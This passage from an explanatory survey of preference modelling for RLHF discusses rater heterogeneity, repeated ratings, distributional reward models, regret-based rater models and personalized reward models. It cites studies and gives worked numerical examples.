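| Inverse temperature | Share of the best average utility that standard training guarantees | Most that any method can guarantee from one rating per person |
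|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 92% |
| 5 | 16% | 39% |

The guarantees are weaker for reliable raters because their choices reveal less about how much they care. In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original. Under that constraint, the worst loss from standard training can grow exponentially with the inverse temperature, and for some ways of choosing which answers to compare, it has no limit. Nash learning, an alternative, is designed to find a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of the comparisons. It keeps the best possible guarantee, which is only 39% at an inverse temperature of 5.

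### What repeated ratings add

The developer can distinguish the uniform group from the split one by asking each person to rate the same pair twice.

| One person's two ratings | Uniform group | Split group |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 36% | 60% |
| One of each | 48% | 0% |
| B both times | 16% | 40% |

Ten people would usually be enough, since the chance that nobody in a uniform group of ten chooses each answer once is about 0.15%. But the calculation assumes that people judge the pair afresh the second time. Someone who remembers her first rating may repeat it, which would make a uniform group look split.

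Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove, in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, that the number of times each person must rate the same pair to rank answers by average utility grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the developer needs to detect. More people can't make up for too few repeats, because *d* ratings of a pair from each person determine only the first *d* moments of the distribution, across people, of the probability of choosing one answer over the other. Two populations can share all of those moments and still differ in which answer is better on average.

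One of their algorithms scores each person's record by

(*H*<sub>w</sub> − *H*<sub>d−w</sub>)/β,

where *w* is the number of times the person picked A and *H*<sub>k</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*. With β = 1 and three ratings, someone who picks A every time counts for 1.83, while someone who picks it twice counts for 0.5. The algorithm averages these scores over people, so consistent raters have more influence than they would in a simple tally.

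With β = 1, their bound on the algorithm's bias implies that 12 repeats are needed to detect a gap of 0.1, and 18 to detect a gap of 0.01. With β = 5, about 380 repeats are needed even for a gap of 0.1. These are worst-case figures. In simulations, their algorithm that needed the fewest ratings used an average of only 1 to 2.24 per person and task, although some cases took more. Real data may not include even that many. Aiyer and Shao cite 240,000 Arena votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all pairs.

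### What remains open about strength

Repeated ratings can't show how strongly raters feel if the raters never make errors. The split group would give the same ratings if the 60% valued A at 1 and B at 0, and the 40% valued A at 0.50 and B at 0.55. The averages would then be 0.80 for A and 0.22 for B, so A would be better.

If people do make errors, the developer still has to know how reliable each person is. Aiyer and Shao assume one known inverse temperature for everyone. Suppose the 60% pick A 73% of the time and the 40% pick B 88% of the time, giving log-odds of about 1 and 2. If everyone's inverse temperature is 2, the utility gaps are 0.5 and 1, and B is better on average by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If the minority's inverse temperature is 4 instead, their gap is only 0.5, and A is better on average by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The choice probabilities are the same in both cases, so the developer could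 not distinguish them even with unlimited repeated ratings from known raters.

Error-free rankings of several answers have a similar limit, since they don't show how strong a rater's preferences are. But rankings do show which preferences occur together in one person. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of rater, and that the developer needs rankings of at least three answers to do so.

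The developer could ask for scores instead. In PRISM, a set of ratings from people in many countries, participants score answers on a 100-point scale. *PEARL* (2026) finds that people's average scores for the same language model vary widely, with a standard deviation of more than 13 points even for the model they agree on most. *PEBS* (2026) points out that people use the scale differently, which may explain some of this variation. Someone who scores two answers 90 and 70 may not prefer the first more strongly than someone who scores them 60 and 50.

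*ResponseRank* (2025) learns from comparisons ranked by preference strength. Its assumptions still allow utilities to shift by a constant, and it can meaningfully compare strengths only between answers connected by similar training comparisons.

### A distribution of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. One version predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context may be affecting the ratings. They also compute *r*², the share of the variation in scores that differences between the answers explain.

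They tested this on ratings in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In the normal version, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings alone, and 0.53 for the two combined without labels. In the other version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because a value of 0.53 came from two criteria in the normal version and one in the other, a developer should compare values only within one version.

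They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The "cautious" versions score each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution.

| Reward model | Ratings used | Harmful answer scored higher | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
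| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The richer models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks until the developer applied a cautious decision rule, so the improvement came from that rule as well as from the distribution. The test also measured only scores, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

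These models can't recover average utility either. They treat the scores of two answers as independent, but in the split group the people who dislike A are the ones who love B. Even with the correct distribution for each answer, the model would predict that A wins only when a rater values A at 0.55 and B at 0.50. Under independence, the probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, but A actually wins 60% of the time. To fit the ratings, the model has to distort the distributions, and the version that uses normal distributions will always give A the higher mean.

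### Raters who judge by regret

Raters don't always compare finished answers. They may compare short clips of behaviour, such as a few seconds of a robot's movement, and developers usually assume that they compare the sum of the rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

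regret = *V*\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + *V*\*(end)],

where *V*\* is the best total reward available from a state.

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the destination and another shows two steps away from it. The rewards sum to −2 in both, so a rater who compares sums is indifferent. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. A rater who compares regret, with an inverse temperature of 1, picks the first clip 98% of the time.

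Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited ratings of every pair of clips are enough to identify the optimal policies. Clips of optimal behaviour have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show the best actions in each state. This works even if raters never make errors.

Summed reward gives no such guarantee in three cases:

- Raters make no errors. Suppose a gamble either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability, and the alternative pays 0. Raters rank winning above the safe payment and the safe payment above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.
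- The task can end at different times. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length. But if each step now earns 1 instead of costing 1, the best policy is to keep driving and never arrive.
- Each clip lasts one step and the developer doesn't know the discount factor. The ratings are the same for any discount factor, although the best policy may not be.

The regret model has the same unknown reward function, so it isn't more flexible. It extracts more information from the ratings by assuming that raters can recognise optimal behaviour. If a rater doesn't know about a short cut, their ratings would lead to wrong inferences under this model.

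To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a delivery game, including its rewards, and asked them to compare clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average log loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, against 0.69 for guessing. With random subsets of about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

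This comparison favoured the summed-reward model in one way, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, the model led to worse driving than choosing actions at random. But participants knew the rewards and had practised the game, which probably made optimal behaviour easier to recognise.

Later work suggests that confusing the two models can be harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that if people judge by regret and the developer assumes summed reward, the fitted function measures how much worse each action is than the best one. An agent that maximises this function can still choose the right actions in the same environment, but the function may mislead it in a different one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to make raters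 fit the model, by training them or rewording the question. When the researchers trained people to judge by regret, the summed-reward model still learned reward functions that led to good performance, perhaps for the same reason.

The two models of the rater make identical predictions if each rated answer ends the conversation, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. Their predictions can differ in longer conversations. A clarifying question may have little value in itself but lead to a much better answer, and a rater who judges by regret would give it credit for that.

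### Richer rater models on real ratings

The simplest extension of Bradley-Terry gives each rater her own reliability. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares a model of this kind, BBQ, with a Bayesian version of Bradley-Terry that ignores differences in rater quality. The two performed about equally well when there were few raters or few comparisons from each, and BBQ did better as either number grew. Crowd-BT, an older model with rater reliability, could do worse than a model without it when data were sparse, because there was too little data to estimate reliability. The models differed in how often they put the right item first, but their full rankings were about equally accurate.

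A more ambitious extension learns a separate reward function for each person, often by pooling data across people. The amount of data per person varies widely. After filtering, the benchmark in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) has a median of 7 pairs per person from Chatbot Arena and 22 from PRISM. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains on 100 or 150 pairs per person from ratings of Reddit summaries, and adapts to new people with 50. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a sample from the Community Alignment data set with a median of 225 pairs per person.

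Suppose a person picks the shorter answer 60% of the time, and the developer wants to distinguish her from someone who doesn't care about length and picks it 50% of the time. With 22 pairs, her observed rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the difference between them. With 225 pairs, the standard error is about 3 points. Even for one simple taste like this, it takes about 100 pairs for the difference to reach two standard errors. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* warns that finding no effect in PRISM may reflect the small number of ratings per person.

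Results that favour personal models also need careful interpretation. The benchmark with 7 and 22 pairs includes only pairs on which five automated judges strongly disagreed, so personal models have more to gain there than in ordinary use. Other studies supplement scarce human ratings with artificial ones. *Drift* (2025) first uses invented personas with an average of 7,645 examples each, then tests its method on PRISM, which has 19.5 per person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) adds ratings by language models to PRISM. A personal model that predicts those added ratings well has partly learned how a language model imitates people.

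Even with plenty of ratings, giving each person one reliability parameter may be the wrong way to make a model more flexible. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that models with such a parameter usually keep a person's reliability fixed across contexts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tried to predict raters' inconsistency in two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, from their demographics and psychological traits. The effects were small and unstable, and in PluriHarms inconsistency varied more between topics than between people. A rater may therefore be careful when judging answers about recipes but careless when judging answers about politics, and a model that gives her a single reliability could misrank her preferences, as the one-temperature model did with X and Y.
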